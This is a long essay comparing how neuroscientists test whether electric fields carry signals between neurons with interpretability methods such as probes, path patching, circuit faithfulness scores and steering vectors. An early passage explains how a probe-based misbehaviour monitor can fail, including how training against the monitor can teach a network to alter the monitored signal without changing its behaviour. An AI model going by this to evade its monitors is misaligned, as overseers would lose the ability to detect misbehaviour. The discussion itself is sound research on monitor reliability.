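For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a signal is used. Heart sounds are useful to a doctor even if the body doesn't use them. Ritchie and colleagues give the example of brain–machine interfaces, which decode neural activity to move a cursor or a prosthetic limb. The designers of these interfaces pay little attention to whether the decoder resembles anything in the brain, because they draw no conclusions about how the brain works. Similarly, a probe that warns when a language model is about to misbehave can work well even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe reads.

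A monitor that reads a byproduct stays accurate only while the byproduct keeps its relationship to what it tracks. Suppose we change the idle-unit network so that it has two inputs, x1 and x2, that always agree in ordinary data. The unit h1 copies x1, the unit h2 copies x2, and the output is 2h1. A monitor that reads h2 predicts the output perfectly on ordinary data, but it is wrong when x1 and x2 differ, either in an unusual input or in one an attacker constructs. Ordinary changes in the data can also weaken the relationship. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on scenes in one visual style and tested them on another, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

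Changes to the network can do the same. If a developer steers or retrains the model in a way that alters h1, the output changes but h2 still encodes the old answer. Training against the monitor is riskier still. If the developer penalises the network whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the network can learn to change h2 without changing its behaviour, which doesn't depend on h2. A monitor on h1 is harder to defeat this way because changing h1 also changes the output, but the network might still learn to send the same information by another route. So a developer who relies on a probe should retest it on fresh examples of the behaviour itself after every round of training, and should be especially wary if the only evidence for the probe is its past accuracy.

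## Isolating one route by blocking the others

Decoding can't show which route a system uses, because it leaves every route open. Blocking all routes but one is more informative. If activity in one place still affects activity in another, the remaining route can carry the effect. Physiologists have tested whether electric fields can carry effects between neurons by cutting the other connections or blocking them with drugs. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they run a small part of a network and replace the rest.

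Blocking the other routes can show that a route is able to carry a signal, but the intact network may never use that route. Suppose a network's output equals h1 unless h1 is zero, in which case it equals h2. Both units copy an input of +1 or −1, so in the intact network h1 is never zero and h2 has no effect. If a researcher blocks h1 by setting it to zero, the output still follows the input, now through h2. She would be wrong to conclude that h2 normally carries the input to the output.

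Blocking can also hide a route that the system uses. If the output is the product of h1 and h2, setting h1 to zero makes the output zero whatever h2 does, even though reversing the sign of h2 reverses the sign of the output when both units are working. Something like this could happen in brain tissue if a field affects each neuron only slightly and the synapses between neurons amplify the effect, so it matters which synapses an experimenter blocks.

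### Two halves of a slice of cortex

In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between periods of firing (Up states) and silence (Down states). Slices of ferret visual cortex do this spontaneously in a dish, about once every four seconds. In *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) cut such slices in two, at right angles to the cortical layers, and left the halves touching or about 0.3 mm apart. The cut severed every synapse and gap junction between the halves but left the connections within each half intact, so either half could still amplify a weak input. After the cut, each half kept its own rhythm.

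The first test was whether the field crossed the cut. A tiny puff of glutamate, an excitatory neurotransmitter, triggered an Up state in one half. Electrodes in the other half picked up a wave with about 4.3% of the original amplitude. Its amplitude fell from 6.7 µV at a distance of 1.5 mm to 3.5 µV at 3 mm. This wave shows that the field reached the other half, but not that the neurons there responded to it.

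Rebollo and colleagues triggered Up states in one half of each slice at a chosen rate and measured the spontaneous rhythm in the other half. In one slice, driving the first half at 0.66 cycles per second raised the rate in the second from 0.43 to 0.77. When they slowed the driven half to 0.33, the rate in the other half fell to 0.23. Such changes took about 17 seconds on average, and the two rates never matched exactly. They detected an effect in 10 of 16 slices. Changes in one half accounted for 42% of the variance in changes in the other, but this figure appears to include only the ten slices that responded, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

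They also ran several controls.

| Control | What they measured | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strip of Teflon between the halves | Field wave | 9% of the original amplitude, not significantly different from 4.3% without the strip | Glutamate or potassium diffusing through the cut |
| Tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons firing, at the recording site | Field wave, compared with the wave across a cut at the same distance | 11.6 µV against 18.6 µV, not a significant difference | Local firing as the source of the wave |
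| Electrodes at ten locations | Fall of the field wave with distance r | Close to 1/r² (fitted exponent 2.1) | Diffusion, which predicts a bell-shaped curve |
| One half turned upside down | Rhythm in the undriven half | No change in three slices | Any influence that doesn't depend on the orientation of the cells |

The last two results fit the idea that columns of cortex act on each other as electric *dipoles*. The main excitatory cells of the cortex are long and lie side by side. When current enters such a cell at one end and leaves at the other, the two ends act as the opposite poles of a dipole. The voltage around a single pole falls as 1/r, where r is the distance from it, but the voltages from two opposite poles nearly cancel at a distance, so their sum falls as 1/r². A dipole's effect on a neighbouring cell also depends on the neighbour's orientation. In the researchers' computer model,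 a field that excites an upright neighbour inhibits an inverted one.

The controls are less complete than the table might suggest, because the first three tested the field wave and not the change in rhythm. Only the inverted slices tested the rhythm directly, and there were only three. Since 6 of the 16 upright slices also failed to respond, three failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time even if orientation made no difference. Rebollo and colleagues suggest that the 17-second delay is the time the network needs to settle into a new rhythm, but potassium or glutamate could also be building up during it. Repeating the rhythm test with the Teflon in place would help to resolve this.

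### Waves without synapses

Researchers can also leave the tissue whole and block the synapses chemically. Zhang, Ladas and colleagues (2014), in *Propagation of epileptiform activity can be independent of synaptic transmission*, did this in a mouse hippocampus unfolded into a sheet. According to Case Western Reserve University's *CWRU engineers find epileptic activity spreads in a new way*, they induced epileptic activity with a drug, lowered the calcium concentration to stop chemical synapses from working, and added mefloquine, an antimalarial that blocks gap junctions. The activity spread at about 0.1 metres per second with or without the synapses. This is too fast for ion diffusion and doesn't fit conduction along axons, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the electric field was the only remaining candidate.

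They also tested a prediction from their simulations, that the speed of the wave depends on the distance between cells. Drugs that shrank the space between cells sped the wave up, while drugs that widened it slowed the wave and eventually stopped it. This is better evidence than elimination alone, although shrinking the space would also concentrate any potassium the cells release.

*Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (2019), from the same laboratory, extended the result to a rhythm of less than one cycle per second that resembles the rhythm of slow-wave sleep. This rhythm also travelled at about 0.1 metres per second, with or without synapses and gap junctions. A local electric field applied at about the strength the tissue produces could modulate or block the wave.

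An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out an alternative. *Ictal wavefront propagation in slices and simulations with conductance-based refractory density model* lists four proposed mechanisms for the spread of seizure-like activity: synapses, the diffusion of potassium, electric fields, and *electrodiffusion*, in which a voltage gradient helps to move ions through the fluid between cells. Gap junctions are another possible route. *Propagating Activity in Neocortex, Mediated by Gap Junctions* describes activity spreading through a network of inhibitory neurons joined by gap junctions, further than researchers had shown before and more easily when potassium is raised. If mefloquine left some gap junctions open, they might have contributed. Low calcium, which blocks the synapses, also makes neurons more excitable and strengthens their field interactions, so it may make the remaining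 route stronger than usual.

Durand's *Neural WiFi* describes two of the laboratory's experiments that answer some of these doubts. In the first, the researchers cut the hippocampal slice right through, severing axons, synapses and gap junctions, because reviewers had found the idea hard to believe. Waves still crossed the gap if it was no wider than 0.4 mm. In the second, they used a *field clamp*, a circuit that measures the field in the tissue and cancels it with an opposing field. The wave stopped at the clamp.

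The clamp is probably the strongest evidence because it acts on the field itself rather than on the other possible routes. If a wave stops when the clamp holds the field at zero, it depends on the field at that point. The main remaining doubt is that the cancelling current might inhibit neurons directly, which would stop the wave no matter what carried it.

### From the slice to the intact brain

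These experiments make it likely that fields can pass activity between neurons over a fraction of a millimetre, but they are much weaker evidence that fields do so in a healthy, intact brain. Most of the tissue was in slices, often in altered solutions, and much of the activity was epileptic or deliberately triggered. Durand reports that waves also crossed a complete cut in the hippocampus of living mice, but these results were preliminary, and the cut had again removed the competing routes.

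The waves travel at the same speed whether or not synapses are blocked, which is the most relevant evidence about intact tissue. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest a common mechanism. If synapses normally carried the wave, blocking them would probably change its speed. But two different mechanisms could produce similar speeds by coincidence, especially if the blocking treatment also makes the neurons more excitable.

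Another objection is that the original rhythms were very slow and involved many neurons firing together, which produces unusually strong fields. In Rebollo and colleagues' own model, field effects would change a neuron's firing rate by only about 1% in an unsynchronised, wakeful state. Chiang and Durand (2022) partly answer this objection in *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction*. They used laser light to trigger faster and weaker waves, at 5 to 50 cycles per second, in genetically modified hippocampal slices. The waves were too small to make the neurons spike, yet they crossed a cut at about 0.1 metres per second. Their fields were about 0.6 mV/mm along the dendrites and 0.3 mV/mm along the cell layer, below the 1 mV/mm that researchers often treat as the minimum for an applied field to affect a neuron's membrane. Tetrodotoxin reduced the waves'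 amplitude by about 86% but did not stop them, which suggests that sodium channels amplify them. Chiang and Durand say that the waves' function is unknown.

Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, call the 2019 cut experiments definitive. That may be fair if it means only that field transmission is possible, but they argue that fields play a central role in the brain, a conclusion that goes well beyond slices. The best-known negative result dates from 1951, when Karl Lashley and colleagues reported placing gold foil and metal pins in the visual cortex of monkeys to disrupt any fields there. They found no disturbance of vision. Hunt and MacIver object that the relevant fields permeate the whole tissue, so the metal would not have removed them. This objection weakens Lashley's conclusion but is not evidence that vision depends on fields.

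Nobody seems to have published a failure to replicate the recent experiments, but few independent groups seem to have tried. *Fields or firings?*, another review by proponents, attributes the strongest evidence to Durand's team. Rebollo and colleagues worked separately, in Barcelona and near Paris, so their result is especially valuable despite the small samples.

### Sending a change along one path

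In an artificial network, a researcher can send a change down one route without damaging the others. The method, *path patching*, works like activation patching, except that the value copied from the other run travels along only one chosen connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the effect of the connection from component i to component j as

s_ij(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x; e_ij := h̃_ij))

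Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, M is a measure of that output, such as the probability of the right answer, and h̃_ij is the substituted value on connection e_ij.

For example, suppose a = x, b = 2a and y = a + b. The unit a affects the output directly and also through b. With x = 1 the output is 3, and with x = −1 it is −3. If we run the network on x = 1 but send a's value from the x = −1 run only along the direct connection, the output is −1 + 2 = 1, an effect of 2. If we send that value only to b, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, an effect of 4. Because this network is linear, the two effects add up to 6, the effect of changing a everywhere. In a nonlinear network, the separate effects may not add up to the total.

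*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applies the method to sentences about a war that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending is a number above 32. To measure the direct effect of one block in layer 10 on the output, the researchers replaced the block's value with its value from a sentence with the year 1701, but only on the direct route to the output. The components in layer 11 still received the normal value. The researchers could also measure how much the attention in layer 10 affected the output *through* that block, by patching the direct route and the route through layer 11 together.

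*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) makes this isolation precise by copying every shared component, so that each path through the network has its own copy of the input. The researcher can then change the input to some paths and not others. The resulting effect on the output matches what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so in large models researchers usually patch single connections.

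We learn more about the intact system from path patching than from cutting a slice. The cut removes whatever the synapses normally carry, whereas the unpatched connections in a network keep their normal values. Path patching gives correct results both in the network with the backup unit, where patching h2 has no effect because h1 is still working, and in the network that multiplies its units, where patching h2 reverses the output.

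The effect of one path can be misleading if other paths oppose it. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measured the contributions of 16,384 paths in a small image network. The absolute values of these contributions added up to a median of 6.2 times the net output, because positive and negative contributions largely cancelled. A researcher who tested only one strong positive path could easily overestimate how much of the output it explains.

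### Running a circuit alone

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly performs a particular task. To test one, researchers run the network with the circuit intact and replace the activations of everything outside it. This is much closer to cutting the slice. *Faithfulness* measures how closely the isolated circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

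f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If the full network scores 5, the empty circuit 1 and the isolated circuit 4, then f = 3/4. A circuit that matches the full network scores 1, and one that does no better than the empty circuit scores 0.

The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) traced the circuit with path patching. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), they chose one *attention head* (one of several units in a layer that carry out attention) as the sender and other components as receivers, and averaged the effect of the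 path between them over many pairs of prompts.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three different names. They then measured how strongly the circuit and the full model each preferred the right name to the wrong one, using the difference between the two names' *logits*, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The circuit's difference was 87% of the full model's.

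Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this figure depends heavily on details of the test. The original researchers had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from single other sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing activations at every position in the text instead of respecting the positions the circuit specified. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

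The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the totals gives 3.5/4.1, or about 85%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 500%, gives nearly 290%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which is less sensitive to outliers but can hide them. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

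They argue that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. Replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. If a researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero instead, the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name. In the backup network, replacing h1 with zero, or with its average (also zero), makes h2 look like a perfectly faithful circuit. But copying in h1 from a run with the opposite input flips the output, and h2 fails the test. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the replacement.

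### Circuits made of features

Attention heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so even an accurate circuit built from them can be hard to understand. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders instead. Because these autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, the researchers also treated each reconstruction error as a component of the network. They used gradients to estimate each component's effect, kept the components whose effects exceeded a threshold, and did the same for the connections.

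They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents *are*". About 100 components accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and about 500 for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Accounting for half of the performance with neurons took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because a single error component can contain a great deal of information. Removing the error components from the residual stream severely damaged performance.

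Marks and colleagues also measured *completeness* by removing the circuit and running the rest of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines completeness as whether the circuit includes all the components that the model uses for the task. Removing only a few of the most important features eliminated the models' performance on the task.

The circuits that they interpreted in detail were much less faithful. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees *have*", they chose circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 components in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and others detected the end of the intervening clause and helped carry the subject's number past it. This explanation may describe a real part of the computation, but most of the models' performance depends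 on something outside the circuits.

### How well circuit methods work

Researchers can now search for circuits automatically. One early method, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection and deleting it if the effect falls below a threshold. This is slow in large models. *Attribution patching* is faster because it uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once. A refinement averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs or activations.

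Mueller and colleagues compared these and other methods in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They measured faithfulness at circuit sizes from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of their scores, the circuit–model distance, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 over this range, so lower is better. For a specially trained model whose circuit they knew, they instead measured how often a method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

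| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, values from a contrasting input | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
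| The same, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| The same, gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Averaging gradients over inputs did best overall. Values from a contrasting input usually produced better circuits than average values, partly because the final test also used contrasting inputs. Surprisingly, patching each connection exactly did not always beat the approximations. It had the best score for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it because it was so slow. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss two that can substitute for each other.

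In a competition later in 2025, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two simple ideas helped. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, which did especially well on circuit–model distance. Another averaged the results of several methods and did best on a second score, which rewards circuits for performing the task well even if they outperform the full model. A third team isolated whole paths from input to output. On the indirect-object task, its method did very well in GPT-2, scoring 0.02 (lower is better), but poorly in Qwen, scoring 0.57. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner.

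The choice of score still matters for newer methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its method, JuntaLearner, with an existing one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. One score subtracts the distance between each circuit and the full model from 1, then adds up the results. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0. MAttr did better on the score that rewards performance, but mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model, which is a fault if the goal is to understand how the model works.

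### Whether a faithful circuit is the right one

A circuit can score perfectly on faithfulness even if its top attention heads aren't the ones researchers expected. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six search methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and measured each circuit's faithfulness with everything outside it set to zero. One method's circuit scored 1.000, but none of its top attention heads were in the established circuit. Another method recovered two thirds of the established heads but scored only 0.217. Some disagreement is expected because the established circuit came from tests that used averages instead of zeros, but this probably doesn't explain a total lack of overlap.

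Faithfulness can also be a poor guide for choosing between similar circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same search method and finds pairs in which the more faithful circuit does worse on new examples. In one setting, choosing the more faithful circuit from these misranked pairs lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Researchers cannot easily correct such mistakes by checking against the right circuit, because there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026).

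The most useful additional check is to remove the circuit from the otherwise intact model. *MechRL* (2026) requires that the behaviour collapse after this removal, and that a random set of connections of the same size fail to reproduce the behaviour. The backup unit h2 would fail the first requirement because removing it from the intact network changes nothing, even though it can do the whole task when h1 is set to zero.

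## Adding a signal with applied electric fields or steering vectors

An experimenter can also supply more of the signal instead of blocking routes. Neuroscientists apply an electric field to brain tissue, and interpretability researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations, which is called *steering*. If behaviour changes, they often conclude that the system's own version of the signal has the same effect.

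The result alone doesn't justify that conclusion. In the two-unit network from earlier, both hidden units copy an input of +1 or −1, and the output is 2h1. Suppose the network also adds h2 − 5 to the output whenever h2 is greater than 5. In normal operation h2 never exceeds 1, so it still has no effect on the output. But a researcher who sets h2 to 10 raises the output by 5. She has shown that some change to h2 changes the output, but not that h2 affects the output at the values the network itself produces, which is usually what we want to know.

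Van Bree and colleagues describe the same gap in studies of brain stimulation. A researcher applies a 10-cycle-per-second electric field to the parietal cortex, finds that people do better or worse on an attention task, and concludes that the cortex's own 10-cycle rhythm affects attention. This assumes that the applied field resembles the natural one in strength and in its pattern over space and time, and that both act by the same mechanism. Steering a language model similarly assumes that the added vector is about as long as the model's own signal, that it is added at the layers and text positions where the signal normally appears, and that the same later components respond to both.

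### Fields applied to slices of cortex

The best-known experiment of this kind on brain tissue is by Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*. They used slices of ferret visual cortex, which produce the slow alternation of Up and Down states that Rebollo and colleagues later studied in their cut slices. Constant fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre (V/m) made the rhythm faster by shortening the Down states, according to Reato, Rahman and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* (2020) gives the threshold as 0.5 V/m. (One volt per metre is the same as one millivolt per millimetre.)

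Earlier experimenters had mostly applied artificial waveforms such as sine waves. Fröhlich and McCormick also played back fields recorded in living animals, and these strengthened the slices' rhythm too (reviewed in Fröhlich and Schmidt, 2013, *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights*). This partly meets the assumption that the applied field varies over time as the natural one does.

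They then built a feedback loop in which a computer read the slice's firing in real time and used it to calculate the field to apply. Positive feedback excited the neurons when they were active, imitating the loop that may exist in an intact brain, and made the Up states come at more regular intervals. Negative feedback made the intervals more variable. Fröhlich and Schmidt take these results as support for the view that the brain's own field shapes the rhythm.

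Ole Paulsen, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, told Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out* (2010) that the negative feedback was the important part, because it showed that the slice's own field contributes to the synchrony. That conclusion seems a little too strong. An opposing field shows what the natural field contributes only if the two roughly cancel, and Scientific American describes the setup as an exaggerated version of the natural loop, with fields about as strong as those in an intact ferret brain. If the slice's own field is 0.2 V/m and the experimenters apply −1 V/m, the neurons experience −0.8 V/m, a reversed field that inhibits them whenever they become active. This could disturb the rhythm even if the original 0.2 V/m had no effect. Durand's field clamp, which holds the field at zero, is a cleaner test of the same idea.

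### How a tenth of a millivolt could matter

Many neuroscientists doubted that such weak fields could do anything, because they hardly change a neuron's voltage. According to Reato and colleagues, each volt per metre changes the voltage at the cell body by no more than 0.2 mV, so Fröhlich and McCormick's threshold field would have changed it by at most 0.1 mV. A resting neuron needs a change of about 25 mV to fire. Van Bree and colleagues report that making a quiet neuron fire takes a field of 20 to 100 V/m.

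However, a weak field can make a neuron that is already about to fire do so slightly sooner or later. In 2011, experimenters tested this on single neurons in slices of rat cortex, using up to twelve electrodes at once. One electrode passed a weak alternating current near the cell while others recorded the voltage inside the cell and just outside it. Drugs blocked the synapses. The field changed the voltage across the membrane by less than 0.5 mV. When the experimenters injected a steady current to make the neurons fire two to four times a second, the field changed the timing of the spikes without noticeably changing their number.

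If a neuron's voltage takes 100 milliseconds to climb the last 10 mV to its threshold, it rises by 0.1 mV per millisecond, so an extra 0.5 mV from the field makes the neuron fire 5 milliseconds earlier. The field also made four neighbouring neurons tend to fire at the same point in its cycle, although no working synapses connected them.

The effect was small and depended heavily on frequency. On a scale from 0 (spikes fall evenly throughout the cycle) to 1 (they all fall at the same point), the average at one cycle per second rose from 0.046 with the weakest field to 0.145 with the strongest, nearly 6 V/m. So even with the strongest field, most of the variation in timing came from something else. The field needed for a detectable effect rose from 0.74 V/m at one cycle per second to about 5.6 V/m at 30 cycles per second.

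Networks of neurons can respond to weaker fields than single neurons can, because a field pushes thousands of cells in the same direction at once and each cell whose firing changes then affects others through its synapses. Reato and colleagues' explanation of Fröhlich and McCormick's results is that near the end of a Down state, the network has recovered from its last burst and a single spike can start the next one, so a tiny push is enough to trigger it. In their account, the end of an Up state is much harder to shift because the cells have exhausted their resources by then. The effect of an added field therefore depends on what the network is doing when the field arrives.

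Each experiment reproduced some natural conditions but not others. Fröhlich and McCormick used natural waveforms and left the synapses working, but their field was uniform across the slice, unlike the brain's own. The 2011 experiment used a field that varied over a fraction of a millimetre, as natural fields do, but it used sine waves and a silenced network.

### The strength of the brain's own fields

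*Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* (2015) collects measurements from the hippocampus, and van Bree and colleagues give a range for slow waves in the cortex. The last three rows of the table are for fields that experimenters produced by passing current through the scalp. The next few paragraphs give the sources for those rows.

| Field | Strength (V/m) |
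|---|---|
| Hippocampus, theta rhythm | 2–4 |
| Hippocampus, gamma rhythm | 0.5 |
| Hippocampus, ripples | 1–2 |
| Hippocampus, sharp waves | 8–14 |
| Cortex, slow waves | 1–2 |
| Monkey hippocampus, current through the scalp | 0.2 on average |
| Monkey visual area V4, current through the scalp | about 1 |
| Human brain, current through the scalp | up to 0.5 |

The figures for natural fields are rough. *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* (2017), for example, puts the theta field at 1–2 V/m, about half the figure in the table. Even so, the fields of slow waves in the cortex are clearly stronger than the 0.5 V/m that affected the ferret slices, so the assumption of matched strength holds up well for slow rhythms.

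Gamma, a faster rhythm of roughly 30 cycles per second or more, has a natural field of about 0.5 V/m, but the single neurons in the 2011 experiment needed about ten times as much at 30 cycles per second. If natural gamma fields do influence neurons, it is probably because the network amplifies their effect. Some evidence for this comes from slices of rat hippocampus in which a drug induces a gamma rhythm. Reato and colleagues describe one experiment in which 0.25 V/m affected the rhythm in 20% of slices and 0.5 V/m in half of them. In their own experiment, a field of 0.2 V/m influenced when neurons fired, but only if the field's frequency matched the rhythm's.

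Van Bree and colleagues conclude that the old objection to ephaptic coupling, that the fields are too weak, is probably wrong. They are more cautious about how widespread the coupling is. A field affects a neuron most when it runs along the length of the cell, so a circuit whose cells lie across the local field might be almost unaffected. Commenting on the ferret experiment in Scientific American, Joseph Francis, a physiologist who had studied similar effects in the rat hippocampus, said researchers still had to find out how much the feedback loop has to do with normal functioning.

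### Current through the scalp

Testing whether fields affect behaviour requires a living animal or person. The usual method is *transcranial alternating current stimulation*, in which electrodes on the scalp pass a weak alternating current through the head. People's performance on various tasks changes during this stimulation, but it is less clear whether the field in the brain causes the change, so recordings from single neurons are especially useful.

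Such recordings come mainly from monkeys. In *Brain stimulation competes with ongoing oscillations for control of spike timing* (2022), researchers applied current in a way that closely imitated its use in people. Using scans of each animal's head, they calculated that the field averaged 0.2 V/m in the hippocampus, deep in the brain, and about 1 V/m in V4, a visual area on the surface. Van Bree and colleagues cite earlier work by Vieira and others in which 0.2 V/m was enough to change spike timing. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations by preferential phase synchronization* (2021) reports that fields below 0.5 V/m could also entrain neurons in ferrets.

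One objection is that the current also stimulates nerves in the skin. These nerves would send a rhythmic signal to the brain through ordinary synapses, and neurons might follow that signal instead of the field. This would break the assumption that the applied and natural fields act by the same mechanism. Vieira's team tested this in monkeys by numbing the skin, and the neurons still followed the current. The objection still matters for studies in people that measure only behaviour, because a tingling scalp can distract participants.

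The other difficulty, named in the title of the 2022 paper, is that stimulation competes with whatever rhythm the neurons are already following. It may pull them away from that rhythm without fully imposing its own. Covelo, Cortada and colleagues (2025), in *Network Desynchronization with Sine Waves*, saw something similar in slices of cortex. At 2 V/m, a slice with a natural rhythm of about one cycle per second followed a field at one cycle per second, but a field at three cycles per second broke the rhythm up. So if performance changes during stimulation, the cause could be the loss of the natural rhythm rather than the added one. The researcher needs a recording from the brain to tell which.

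In people, applied fields are usually weaker than the brain's own. *Spatiotemporal structure of intracranial electric fields induced by transcranial electric stimulation* (2016) reports a maximum of 0.5 V/m for a current of 1 mA, measured with electrodes inside the brain. The 2017 study of sleep measured only 0.16 V/m between its recording electrodes at 2.5 mA, and the stimulation did not entrain the patients' sleep rhythms. The researchers attribute this to the weak field, which seems reasonable. The applied field was about a tenth as strong as the natural one, so the null result is no evidence that the natural field has no effect.

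Researchers also disagree about how strong a field has to be. *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2018) discusses an influential study by Vöröslakos and colleagues, who concluded from recordings in rats that a field must reach 1 V/m to alter firing rates significantly. They estimated that this would require 4 to 6 mA in people, more than twice the usual dose. The review replies that this threshold applies to the rate of firing, whereas alternating current works by changing its timing. The 2011 slice experiment supports this reply, since its fields shifted the timing of spikes without adding any.

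Even if an applied field of 0.5 V/m affects neurons, a natural field of 1 or 2 V/m does not necessarily affect them more, because the effect also depends on how far the field extends. The 2016 measurements suggest that an applied field extends over several centimetres, so it pushes a very large number of neurons in step, and networks amplify that kind of push. A natural field that is stronger but more local may have less effect. The natural field also occurs together with the synaptic activity that produces it, so its separate contribution could be small even if it is real.

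So even if fields of natural strength can shift the timing of spikes, concluding that the brain's own fields change an animal's behavior requires every assumption in the chain to hold.

### Steering vectors and the size of the push

In a network, the experimenter controls the added signal exactly. If h is the activation at some layer, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + a·v

where v is a direction and a is a number that sets the strength and sign of the push. The usual way to find v is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one property, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers often rescale v to length 1, so that a is the distance moved.

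The size of a matters relative to how far the model's own activations vary along v. Suppose activations along v average 3 for polite requests and 7 for rude ones. Setting a = 4, the natural gap, moves a typical polite request to where a typical rude one lies, which is a fair test of whether the model uses the difference. Setting a = 40 moves it to 43, far outside the range the later layers were trained on. The output will probably change, but as with setting h2 to 10 in the network at the start of this section, that doesn't show that the model uses the natural difference. Similarly, the fact that a field of 100 V/m makes resting neurons fire doesn't show that natural fields of 1 V/m affect them.

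A large push also affects more than the intended feature. Language models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse what follows when later computation reads each feature off by projecting the activation onto its direction. If f_j and f_k are two feature directions of length 1, pushing feature j by δ changes the reading of feature k by

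δ (f_j · f_k)

With an overlap of 0.1, a push of 4 changes the other reading by 0.4, which may be negligible. A push of 40 changes it by 4, as much as the original experimenter wanted to change her target feature. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf derive an upper limit on the unintended effect on the output, and the part of the limit due to the intervention grows with δ². The actual effect may be smaller, but the limit is one more reason to distrust a behaviour that appears only at high strength.

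Even a steering vector of natural size can produce an unnatural activation. A rude request normally differs from a polite one in many ways, and adding v changes only one of them, so the model may never have encountered that change without the others. Applied electric fields have the same problem because they reach neurons without the synaptic activity that normally accompanies such fields.

The most basic control for these problems is to add random vectors of the same length as v. If they change the behaviour as much as v does, the model is only reacting to being disturbed, whatever the direction. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf's analysis suggests a stricter control using directions for other real features, which are more likely than random ones to overlap with something the model uses. Sakata and colleagues' edits to parents such as France and Germany passed the random-vector control.

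The researcher should also read the output, because a model that has stopped writing coherent sentences will refuse fewer harmful requests but also do less of everything else. Testing several strengths and both signs helps too, because if a model uses a direction in a simple way, positive and negative values of a should push behaviour in opposite directions. A null result means little unless the same vector at the same strength can change something else.

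### A readable direction that did not steer

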